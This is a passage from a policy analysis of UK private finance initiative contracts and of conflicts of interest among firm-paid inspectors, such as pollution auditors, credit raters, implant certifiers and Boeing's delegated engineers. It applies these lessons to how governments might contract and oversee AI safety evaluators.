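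Departments also had a more practical motive, which was that a PFI project used up little of their investment budget. Five of the six departments that could answer the NAO's question said their budgets would not otherwise have covered the new buildings. In the first 12 years of PFI in health, the deals brought in about £0.9 billion of extra investment a year, about £0.5 billion a year more than the health department was paying out on earlier deals. By 2018 it was signing few new deals and paying more than £2 billion a year for the old ones.

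Scotland provides some evidence of how much the accounting mattered. Its version of the model capped investors' profits and returned any surplus to the public sector. The Institute for Government reports that Scotland began to move away from this version after a ruling that the public sector still controlled the assets, which put the debt back on the government's books. The ruling did not make the profit cap any less useful to taxpayers.

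Public bodies had to show that a PFI deal was good value by comparing its cost with a "public sector comparator", an estimate of what the same project would cost with public money. But a body that concluded that PFI was poor value would probably lose its project, because there was often no other money for it. The comparison also favoured PFI, mainly because of how it accounted for the timing of costs.

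Assessors usually count a future payment as smaller than the same payment today, and the discount rate sets how much smaller. The Treasury used 3.5% a year plus inflation, or 6.09% in all. At that rate, £100 due in 12 years counts as £49. At 2.5%, the government's borrowing cost when it signed the schools deal, it counts as £74. A high discount rate therefore makes the option with later payments look cheaper.

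The table compares ways to pay for a hypothetical £100 million building with no running costs. The government can pay for it at once, or a company can borrow the money at 4% and recover it from the government in 30 equal annual payments. The third row shows an option the official test left out, in which the government borrows the money itself at 2% and repays it over 30 years.

| How the building is paid for | Total cash paid | Cost in the test, discounted at 6.09% |
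|---|---|---|
| Government pays at once | £100m | £100m |
| Company borrows at 4% | £173m | £79m |
| Government borrows at 2% | £134m | £61m |

The test compares the first two rows, which makes the company appear £21 million cheaper. If the government can spread its payments too, public finance is £18 million cheaper. When the NAO made the same correction to real assessments, the better option changed from private to public in most cases.

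The Treasury rejected the NAO's criticism and said its tests were rigorous. It did not consider the government's borrowing costs relevant to the choice, although Germany and the United States take them into account. A reasonable argument for the Treasury's view is that governments borrow at low rates because they can raise taxes to repay lenders, not because their building projects are safe. Taxpayers still bear the risk that a project goes wrong, so a fair comparison should add the cost of that risk to the public option.

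The test included adjustments for optimistic budgets and for the risks that the company would take on. These raised the estimated cost of the public option more than that of the private one, but the NAO found no evidence to support their size. That evidence could only have come from the results of finished projects, which the Treasury had not collected.

### The policy in 2026

The government's infrastructure strategy of June 2025 ruled out a return to PFI or PF2 but left room for other private finance. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported that the government would consider partnerships where a project earns revenue, where the company takes on suitable risks and where taxpayers get good value. The government would use them for taxpayer-funded projects only "in very limited circumstances", a phrase quoted by another law firm, Pinsent Masons.

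In July 2026, the government confirmed that it would open 250 neighbourhood health centres in England. It plans to open 120 by 2030 and the rest by 2035. Of the first 120, 70 will be new buildings, and 56 of those will use private finance (Tanner (2026), *Four in five new neighbourhood health centres to be built*). The minister responsible had said in March that officials were still developing the contract model, and in October the construction company Wates was still calling for a new one. *Neighbourhood Health Centres* (Smyth (2026)) adds that PFI was only one strict form of partnership. The new model therefore has no record yet to judge it by.

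However, the King's Fund, a health think tank, reports that all the investment in the centres will now appear on the government's balance sheet from the first day. This removes much of the old incentive to use private finance to hide debt. But some of the investment won't count against the health department's own budget, so the department may still favour private finance more than its cost justifies.

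Industry wants the government to go further. The CBI, which represents British businesses, wants it to consider partnerships for more projects that earn no revenue. Lord Hutton, who chairs the association of partnership investors, told Peart (2025) that private finance had shown it could deliver projects on time and on budget, and promised simpler and more transparent contracts. PwC's *UK Budget 2025* (2025) argues that partnerships commit the public sector to long-term maintenance and so prevent future backlogs.

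PwC's point about maintenance is probably the best of these. The government could get the same protection without private finance by setting money aside for repairs or signing a separate maintenance contract, just as it could control construction costs with a fixed-price contract. But the NAO found that public bodies rarely protect their maintenance budgets this way. PFI stopped them from neglecting their buildings, although it also committed them to payments they could hardly ever reduce.

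In 2025 the Committee of Public Accounts recommended that the Treasury work out which kinds of finance suit which kinds of project, and publish a central database of privately financed infrastructure. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government's reply that October, accepts both recommendations but treats the first as already done, because officials compare the options for each project before approving it. It promises more data by May 2027 through a list of planned projects, which would leave out completed ones and old PFI deals. A separate annual publication gives the dates, payments and investors for PFI deals, but neither source would show whether privately financed projects were worth the money.

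### What carries over to AI testing

The most famous objection to PFI, the cost of finance, matters less for an AI laboratory because its equipment wears out or becomes obsolete so much sooner. The NAO illustrates the cost with a £100 million loan, repaid in equal annual instalments over 30 years. The same calculation over five years, a plausible life for computing equipment, gives much smaller amounts:

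| Length of loan | Interest at 2% | Interest at 4% | Rise in total repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | £34m | £73m | 30% |
| 5 years | £6m | £12m | 6% |

A laboratory that replaced its equipment every five years would have to borrow again each time. Over 30 years the higher rate would cost it about £37 million extra, almost as much as for the building, but it would have bought £600 million of equipment.

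Interest rates of 2% are also out of date. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) puts borrowing costs across the G7 at or near their highest for decades. A higher starting rate changes little, since going from 5% to 7% would raise total repayments by 24% over 30 years but only 6% over five. Investors might demand a larger premium from an AI laboratory than from a hospital, which has a guaranteed tenant. Even at 10%, though, the interest on the five-year loan would be about £32 million, less than half the interest on the 30-year loan at 4%. Much of a laboratory's spending probably goes on salaries and rented computing power, which need no long-term loan.

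PFI's main successes apply only partly to AI safety testing. A government could agree a fixed price for building a simulated network like Zero Energy, but that would not resolve the greater uncertainty about what the network should test. The lesson about maintenance is more useful. Tests need constant renewal, which a department short of money could easily put off, as hospitals put off repairs. Setting aside money for new tests in advance would help, whoever runs the laboratory.

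A lack of performance data would matter as much for AI testing as it did for hospitals. If a government pays a company to test models but keeps no record of the results, it will be no better able to judge the arrangement after ten years than when it signed. Useful records would include what each test cost, whether other testers could confirm its findings, and which dangers were discovered only after the model's release.

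Public and private provision would be easier to compare in AI testing than in construction. A government could send the same model to its own laboratory and to a contractor and compare their findings, whereas it would not build the same hospital twice to find out which method is cheaper. The Stockholm ambulance study was informative because public and private crews served the same streets. Developers would have to give both sets of testers access, and the comparison would not reveal a danger that both missed, but it would still provide better evidence than the UK has on any of its PFI deals.

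A similar accounting incentive could arise in AI safety testing. If the law required AI developers to hire and pay private evaluators, the testing would cost the government almost nothing, while a public laboratory would appear in its budget every year. A finance ministry might prefer private evaluation for that reason alone. But developers would still pay for the testing and pass some of the cost on to their customers, and the government's saving would not show which testers were better at finding dangers.

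## What did long contracts do to flexibility and accountability?

A PFI contract usually tied a public body to one company for 25 to 30 years. The National Audit Office noted in 2018 that the Treasury doesn't normally let departments sign contracts for longer than seven years. PFI contracts were longer because investors needed decades to recover the cost of a building. Over that time, a town may end up with far fewer schoolchildren, or a hospital may start treating more patients at home. The public body then has to change the contract or keep paying for something it no longer needs.

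### Why small changes became expensive

A PFI company's lenders rely on the annual charge for repayment. Changes to the building or the service can put that income at risk, so a public body often needed the agreement of the company's investors, and sometimes its lenders, who charged fees for dealing with the request. One local council wanted about £60,000 of building work at a PFI school, and fees took the price above £100,000. After the council objected, the company reduced some of its own fees, but the bank fees still came to £20,000, a third of the cost of the work.

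Liverpool City Council had a bigger problem with Parklands High School, which cost about £24 million to build. By 2018 the school was empty, but the council was still paying around £4 million a year for it. The NAO estimated that the council would pay £47 million between 2017–18 and the end of the contract in 2027–28. Under public finance, the council would still have had to repay its loans for the empty school, but it could have cut most of the upkeep and sold or reused the building without negotiating with investors.

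Leaving a contract early was also expensive. The public body had to repay the company's debt and usually compensate its shareholders. Many companies had bought interest rate swaps, which replace a variable interest rate with a fixed one. When rates fell after 2008, the swaps became costly to cancel. The NAO found 33 large deals with swaps and £10 billion of debt in total. Cancelling the swaps would have cost £2.3 billion on top of the debt. Interest rates have risen since, so cancelling them would probably cost less now.

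The Treasury began a campaign in 2011 to save money on existing contracts. The NAO estimated that the campaign reduced future charges by only about 1%. Queen's Hospital in Romford cut its charge by around 2% by accepting less service, including one hot meal a day for patients instead of two.

### Why governments kept renegotiating

Although these contracts were hard to change, the two sides often renegotiated them within a few years. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating*, examined more than 1,000 concessions that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. Under a concession, a company runs a service such as a water network for a fixed period and collects the revenue. Guasch counted only significant changes that the contract had not provided for, not routine price reviews. The parties renegotiated 30% of all the contracts, 55% of those in transport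 and 74% of those in water. Most of the contracts were meant to run for 15 to 30 years, but renegotiation came after an average of 2.2 years.

Companies asked for 61% of these renegotiations, governments for 26%, and the two sides jointly for the rest. The new terms usually favored the companies. Prices rose in 62% of the renegotiated contracts and fell in 19%, and in 69% the company got more time to make the investments it had promised.

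*Contract Renegotiation of Transport PPP Projects* (Guasch, Benitez and colleagues, 2014) gives a higher renegotiation rate of 68% for Latin America in a later count. It also lists rates of 40% for American highways and 55% for British contracts in all sectors, so the problem isn't confined to countries with weak institutions.

A company that expects to renegotiate can afford to bid less than the work will cost. Suppose two companies bid to build a road. The first is the better builder, and the second is better at getting extra money out of governments later:

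| | Better builder | Better negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of building the road | £100m | £110m |
| Expected gain from renegotiation | £10m | £25m |
| Lowest bid that breaks even | £90m | £85m |
| Final cost to the public | £100m | £110m |

The second company wins with the lower bid, and the public eventually pays £10 million more. Guasch warned that auctions could select companies this way. *The company you keep* reaches a similar conclusion from a model of transport contracts, in which countries that readily renegotiate attract less efficient companies that are better at renegotiating.

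Governments may want to renegotiate as well. Engel, Fischer and Galetovic (2019), in *Soft budgets and endogenous renegotiations in transport PPPs*, studied 59 highway contracts in three countries:

| | Chile | Colombia | Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway contracts | 20 | 25 | 14 |
| Contracts with at least one renegotiation | 17 | 21 | 10 |
| Total renegotiations | 58 | 430 | 47 |
| Average years to the first renegotiation | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
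| Average amount renegotiated, as a share of initial investment | 16.5% | 85.1% | 13.7% |

Peru's contracts had run for less than four years on average, so its totals would probably have grown. Colombia signed its first contracts without detailed road designs, which may explain some of its many changes.

In Chile and Peru, governments led most of the renegotiations. Engel and colleagues argue that ministers used them to build more than their budgets allowed. After floods in Santiago in 2001, the Chilean government wanted storm drains that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It added them to the contracts for three urban highways instead of paying for them from the budget, and payments were due to start several years later. In Chile, about 60% of the public cost of renegotiations fell on later governments.

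This arrangement suits a low bidder, which can recover its losses on the original road through the price of the extra work. Requiring competitive bids for the extra work would not stop ministers from passing costs to their successors. Engel and colleagues recommend counting the full investment as government spending from the start, which would remove the main reason for hiding it in a renegotiation.

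### Rigid contracts as protection against favouritism

Political scrutiny, as well as lenders, makes public contracts rigid. A shopping centre can change its arrangement with a car park operator with a phone call. If a mayor did the same, a political opponent could accuse the mayor of doing a favour for a friend.

Beuve, Moszoro and Saussier (2019), in *Political Contestability and Public Contract Rigidity*, tested this idea on 279 French car park contracts that one company had signed with 132 public authorities and 24 private customers, such as clinics and airports. They searched the contracts for clauses that impose strict procedures and penalties or leave little room for adjustment. Public contracts contained more of these clauses than private ones, and authorities used them more when local elections were closely contested. The clauses also protect the company, since a newly elected mayor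 cannot easily rewrite the contract.

A public body that cannot adjust a contract informally has to amend it formally. Using a similar set of contracts, Beuve, Moszoro and Spiller (2023) found that public car park contracts were renegotiated 7–13% more often than private ones. *Contractual Rigidity and Political Contestability* (2021), an earlier version of their paper, argues that frequent renegotiation can show that both sides are willing to adapt, and is not necessarily the sign of weakness that Guasch took it for.

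The number of renegotiations matters less than who benefits from them, and in Latin America users generally lost. Rules against favouritism can also help the existing supplier. *Rigidity in public contracts* (Moszoro, Saussier and Beuve, 2024) found that rigid clauses, especially those about litigation, made public bodies more likely to renew a car park contract. One explanation it offers is that such clauses give the existing operator an advantage over its competitors.

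### Relying on companies to report on themselves

The designers of PFI expected each company to review its own performance and report to the public body. In *Oral evidence* (2025) to the Committee of Public Accounts, Bruce Dalgleish, whose firm manages PFI contracts, compared this to expecting speeding drivers to report themselves to the police.

Public bodies often lacked the information to check contractors' maintenance. The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020) surveyed managers of English contracts that had ended or would end within seven years, and received 75 responses. About 35% said they had too little access to monitor maintenance properly. Of those who had asked for information, 20% found the contractor uncooperative. Some companies ignored requests or refused them because the contract didn't oblige them to answer. But some public bodies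 also put little effort into monitoring, since 30% did not track annual maintenance spending and half kept no register of the assets.

Some contracts entitled the public body to a share of any savings on insurance. The company chose and paid the broker who calculated that share, even though the broker also owed a duty of care to the public body. In one case, the company eventually returned more than £100,000 because it could not justify keeping it. Financial secrecy also made the deals harder for outsiders to judge. Companies had no duty to publish their shareholders' returns until the government introduced PF2 in 2012.

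Subcontracting put another company between the public body and the people doing the work. In 2025 the National Audit Office cited a review that had found that some PFI investors kept few staff and left maintenance problems to subcontractors. If the heating fails in a hospital with this arrangement, its managers have to complain to the PFI company, which then has to deal with the subcontractor that repairs heating.

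### Carillion and the limits of transferring risk

When Carillion collapsed in January 2018, it left two PFI hospitals unfinished. Their contracts had passed the risk of construction problems to the private sector. But a PFI company is a separate business with limited liability, so its shareholders can lose their investment but don't have to pay to finish the building. The government had to complete the hospitals because patients still needed them.

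A private company can bear the first losses on a project while the public sector bears the risk that the company fails. The Committee of Public Accounts heard that officials sometimes took false comfort from transferring a risk because they assumed the company must be managing it. The Treasury told the committee that contracts now include "living wills", which list the services that depend on a supplier and explain how they would continue if the supplier became insolvent.

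### What happens when contracts end

In the last few years before a PFI building returns to the public sector, the company has a reason to spend as little as possible on maintenance, because its investors can keep what it saves. The public authority can discourage this by withholding some of the annual charge, but only if the penalty costs the company more than the repairs would.

Four of the nine public bodies in the NAO's survey that had already taken back their assets were dissatisfied with the condition they were in. Nine is a very small sample, and these were early contracts with vaguer terms than later ones. But more than a third of all respondents expected a formal dispute, usually about how much repair work the company had to do. About a quarter said their contract didn't specify how, or in what condition, the company should return the assets.

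Investors tend to have more experience in these disputes than public bodies do. Of the 328 public bodies with PFI contracts across the UK, 182 had only one, while the ten largest investors owned more than half of the contracts. A council may be negotiating the end of its first PFI deal with an investor that has already ended several.

Many officials who understood the contracts had also left. In 2016–17, 85% of PFI payments came from decisions made more than ten years earlier. The government's specialist teams had shrunk because there were few new deals. About 60% of those surveyed in 2020 planned to hire consultants to help end their contracts. Some health trusts had already paid consultants a share of the savings the consultants identified, although such savings were very hard to achieve.

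The government has since set up a pool of 60 experts to help public bodies, about one for every 11 remaining PFI contracts. Good preparation helps too. Highways England, which managed several road contracts, started preparing seven to eight years before they ended and agreed with the companies on what unclear clauses meant.

### How long should an AI evaluation contract last?

A contract for AI evaluation could avoid one of the main causes of PFI's rigidity. If the laboratory had little long-term debt, the government would not need a bank's permission to change a test. But political scrutiny would remain, and might be stronger than it is for car parks, because AI developers compete and any of them could complain that an informal change to the tests had favoured a rival.

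An AI contract would also need to change far more often. Models solved Zero Energy as soon as UK AISI began using it in 2026, so a contract that named it as the cyber test would have needed a harder test almost immediately.

The number of model generations a contract spans depends on how often developers release a significantly better model:

| Length of contract | One generation every 6 months | One generation every 12 months |
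|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 | 3 |
| 10 years | 20 | 10 |
| 30 years, as in some PFI deals | 60 | 30 |

UK AISI built Zero Energy in five months. At that pace, a team could finish seven such networks in three years and 24 in ten. Nobody signing a ten-year contract today could usefully describe the last network, so the contract would have to leave most of the important decisions open.

That would encourage evaluation companies to bid low for the tests listed in the contract, knowing that the government would soon need others. By then the winner might be the only contractor with suitable staff and the developers' permission to examine their models, so it could charge much more for the new tests.

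There are still good reasons to fund an evaluator for more than a year or two. Skilled testers may not leave a secure job for a short contract, and a secure facility takes time to build and pay for. An evaluator that depends on each year's budget may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass the government. Funding can also lapse by accident, which nearly happened in April 2025 to the CVE programme, a public catalogue of software flaws.

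These are all reasons to commit money to people and facilities, but none requires the government to fix the tests in advance. It could guarantee a laboratory's core funding for five years, which is within the Treasury's usual limit, and order individual tests every few months. That funding would need to be large enough to keep the team together when there were few orders.

### Terms that limit lock-in

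A break clause lets the buyer end a contract early on terms agreed at the start. Transport for London reported saving £476 million by ending three PFI deals early, and break clauses helped reduce the cost of leaving. Most PFI contracts had no such clause. In an AI contract, the exit payment could cover the provider's remaining rent and a few months of salaries. An evaluator would probably charge somewhat more for a contract the government could end early, but the government would not have to keep paying for outdated work.

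The government should also own the tests and the data they produce. If a provider owned them, its replacement would have to start again, and nobody could compare the new results with the old ones. But under government ownership, the provider would have less reason to develop tests it could not sell elsewhere. The government could reduce this problem by letting the provider use the tests for other customers, as long as that did not expose the answers to developers.

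A duty to publish would address the secrecy that made PFI hard to judge. It could cover the results, the methods, the cost of each test and any changes to the contract. The evaluator would need to withhold details that would help an attacker and test answers, which might otherwise end up in a model's training data. The contract should list these exceptions in advance and set a deadline for publication, so that neither the developer nor the minister could delay an awkward report indefinitely.

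Guasch's data suggest that having a regulator in place and setting performance targets also help protect against renegotiation. Governments and companies renegotiated 17% of contracts where a regulator already existed and 61% where there was none. They renegotiated 18% of contracts that set performance targets and 70% of those that specified investments. These are simple comparisons, so other differences between the contracts may explain part of the gaps. But they support paying an AI evaluator for what it detects, perhaps using the reference models described earlier, rather than for how much equipment it buys.

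Colombia and Peru have banned renegotiation for an initial period. That rule would suit AI testing poorly because the first new model might require a change. Another proposal from Guasch and colleagues would work better. It allows only changes that keep the deal's financial value the same, so the provider is paid for extra work but can't recover losses from a low bid. An outside panel could check the price, and the government could publish each request with its reasons for accepting or refusing it.

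Finally, the government needs a right to take over if the provider fails. For a hospital, that mainly means getting control of the building. An AI laboratory's software and equipment would be of little use without people who understood them, and a contract cannot force employees to stay. The government would therefore need some testers of its own who knew the provider's methods well enough to continue the work until it found a new contractor. Developers would also have to agree in advance to give any replacement team the same access to their models.

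## What happens when firms choose and pay their own inspectors?

Under a PFI contract, the government chose and paid the company it relied on, but many private inspectors work for the firm they inspect. Factories hire the people who measure their pollution, and companies hire the accountants who check their books. An inspector who reports something unwelcome may lose the customer.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

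The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid these auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues later worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

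The trial covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new system, which made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
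3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of these factories, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

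Under the old system, many auditors made up their numbers. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories were over the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. They even reported some very clean factories as just below the limit, perhaps because inventing a plausible figure was cheaper than measuring.

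The table shows the approximate results for all pollutants together.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. It also reduced pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of factories' readings within the limit barely changed, probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70%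 of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Evidence from outside the randomized comparison gives some clues. Reported pollution jumped as soon as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. Weaker evidence suggests that the fear of a repeat check also helped.

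Some audit firms in the trial worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. This also counts against the view that auditors are psychologically unable to be impartial about their clients, and it shows that their incentives mattered a great deal.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. The factories now pay the fee, whereas the trial had used money raised for research. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that two other states had considered the model without changing their own systems, and that Gujarat's regulator had still not introduced the repeat visits. Those visits matter because a factory can still offer a bribe to an auditor it did not choose. We therefore can't use the trial's results to judge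 how well the statewide version works.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank could find out what ratings several agencies were likely to give and then hire the one with the highest. Rules for banks and pension funds favoured highly rated securities, so a top rating was worth money whether or not it was accurate.

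The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. It blamed faulty models, a shortage of resources, pressure from paying customers, the pursuit of market share and the lack of meaningful public oversight.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that payment influenced ratings, although honest mistakes in the models could also have contributed. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more commercial team that issued them, so the agency had the expertise to do better. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had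 more business at stake.

The main fault here seems to have been how the credit rating agencies were paid, and there was little public supervision to correct it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no formal powers over the agencies until a 2006 law, which also barred it from regulating their methods.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. European law required a private certifier to approve such products, and PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV checked the implants' design and the factory's quality system, but it announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. French government inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

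The law allowed certifiers to make surprise inspections, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains, but the European Court of Justice (2017) ruled that they had no general duty to do so or to examine the devices. Certifiers could still be liable to patients in some circumstances, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* (2017).

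National courts disagreed about whether TÜV had done enough. A French court ordered it to pay millions of euros in 2013, but an appeal court overturned that decision two years later, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). In 2021 one French appeal court cleared TÜV and another found it negligent. German courts rejected more than 240 claims, according to TÜV Rheinland's own account, *PIP breast implants* (2023).

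Weak public rules seem to have been the bigger problem in this case. The French rulings against TÜV were for carelessness, not for deliberately favouring a customer. But being paid by manufacturers helps explain why certifiers did no more than the rules required. A certifier that tested implants and made unannounced visits would have been more expensive and less popular, and manufacturers could have switched to another. The case heavily influenced the revision of Europe's medical device rules, as Mezher (2017) notes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. Certifiers must now make a surprise visit at least once every five years.

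### Boeing's authority to approve its own aircraft

Some of the people who checked the Boeing 737 MAX worked for Boeing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, because its own staff is limited and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Other countries' regulators do this too. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 approval tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks.

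The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that in 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, an automated flight-control system. The employee did not tell the FAA and was not required to. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of employees with this authority said they had experienced "undue pressure". The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts on other safety issues, and it called this regulatory capture.

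Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote that report, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached some similar conclusions in 2021. It found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the arrangement did not give the authorised employees enough independence. It also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, which suggests that the process was inadequate.

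The inspectors' employment by Boeing and the FAA's supervision were both at fault, but the supervision seems the more serious failure. The inspectors had an obvious conflict of interest, and the FAA knew about it and had the legal power to limit it. The FAA could have kept the riskiest tasks for itself or required the inspectors to report their concerns. Delegation need not lead to disaster, since the FAA had used it for more than 50 years while maintaining an excellent safety record. But the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) still found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories and in its handling of complaints about undue pressure.

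### Where private inspection has worked

Firms also pay for inspections that people have good reason to trust. Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, opened in Chicago in 1894 with support from insurers, who had to pay when faulty electrical equipment started fires. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, and its inspectors make unannounced visits to their factories. The US workplace safety agency approves and audits UL and its competitors.

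Insurers were also behind the first organisation to grade ships, which customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London founded in 1760. Today shipowners choose and pay a classification society to inspect their ships. An owner could look for a lenient society, but insurers normally require a certificate from one they trust. Government inspectors in ports detain unsafe ships, and European port authorities publish each society's record, so a society that passes too many unsafe ships is likely to be found out within a few years.

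Courts can also punish inspectors for mistakes. After the oil tanker Erika broke up off the French coast in 1999, French courts held the Italian classification society that had certified it responsible, along with others. The disaster also shows that classification sometimes fails badly.

This evidence is historical, so it is much weaker than a randomised trial and cannot separate the effect of private inspection from that of the public rules around it. But in both industries, unlike in the earlier cases, insurers lost money when an inspector was wrong and could refuse to rely on that inspector again. Fires and unsafe ships were also common enough for outsiders to notice a pattern, whereas PIP's patients could not see what was inside their implants, and buyers of mortgage securities learned that the ratings were wrong only when the whole market collapsed.

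### Ways to make inspectors more independent

Random assignment and pooled payment have the best evidence, although the Gujarat trial tested them only as part of a package. AI testing would be harder to organise this way. The trial's first year involved 42 audit firms, all doing much the same job. Far fewer organisations can test frontier models, and one that is good at cyber tests may know little about biology. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing, and longer assignments would make sense for AI too.

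Rotation makes a firm change its inspector every few years, which limits how close the two can become. It was clearly not enough in Gujarat, where the old system required factories to change auditors after three years, but each new auditor had the same reason to please the factory as the last one. Three former SEC chairmen supported mandatory rotation for American company auditors in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it. The European Union has since required listed companies to change their audit firms periodically, usually after ten years.

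Another remedy is to stop inspectors from selling other services to the firms they inspect. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. US law now bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The ban removes one reason to be lenient, but auditors still want to keep the audit work, and that motive seems to have been enough to corrupt the reports in Gujarat.

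*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limits of this kind for AI auditors. It also recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before auditors can take jobs with companies they have audited, and says auditors should have no direct financial stake in those companies. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), which reviewed audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, found that most lacked even an external, independent auditor. About two-thirds of the documents it reviewed were only concepts or proposals.

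### Inspecting the inspectors

A government can also let firms choose and pay their auditors, but check the auditors' work. The United States does this through the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation under SEC supervision. Listed companies and brokers fund it through fees. It decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work (every year for the largest firms) and can fine them.

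Some countries barred the PCAOB from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in the United States, so researchers could compare auditors who could be inspected with those who could not. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries and their auditors differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it suggests that even the possibility of inspection makes auditors more careful.

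The PCAOB's position has become less secure recently. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the proposal did not survive in the Senate. In 2026 the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, announced plans to revamp its inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The board has also proposed dropping some of its 2024 rules, including one that would have required the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November 2026 it approved a five-year strategy and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

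The board's latest inspections of the six largest firms had better results than before, according to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026). The firms may be doing better audits, but fewer faults can also mean that inspectors are looking less hard. Inspectors of AI evaluators would face the same ambiguity. Planting known faults, as with the reference models described earlier, would help resolve it.

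### When is reputation enough?

Concern for their reputation sometimes keeps private inspectors from being lenient, as they often argue, because nobody would pay for a certificate that people had stopped trusting. Some evidence suggests that even under Gujarat's old system, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But reputation protects the public only if people discover mistakes and can trace them to the inspector, and the inspector then loses more than it gained by being lenient. The people choosing the inspector also have to want an accurate report, or need one to satisfy somebody who does.

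Suppose an inspector can earn £200,000 by overlooking a fault and keeping a client, but would lose future business worth £10 million if this became public. With a 10% chance of exposure a year later, the expected loss is about £909,000 in today's money, using a discount rate of 10%. An inspector who cared only about money would report the fault. With a 1% chance of exposure ten years later, the expected loss falls to about £39,000, and the same inspector would overlook the fault.

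The inspector can lose its business, but no more than that, whether the harm costs £20 million or £20 billion, so making the possible disaster worse does not change this calculation. Legal liability has the same limit unless the inspector has enough money or insurance to pay. Even the risk of losing a large and valuable reputation may not prevent failures. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms when it approved Enron's accounts, and the scandal destroyed it.

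Customers may also have no good alternative. The three largest credit-rating agencies all made similar mistakes before 2008, and the same three still dominate the market.

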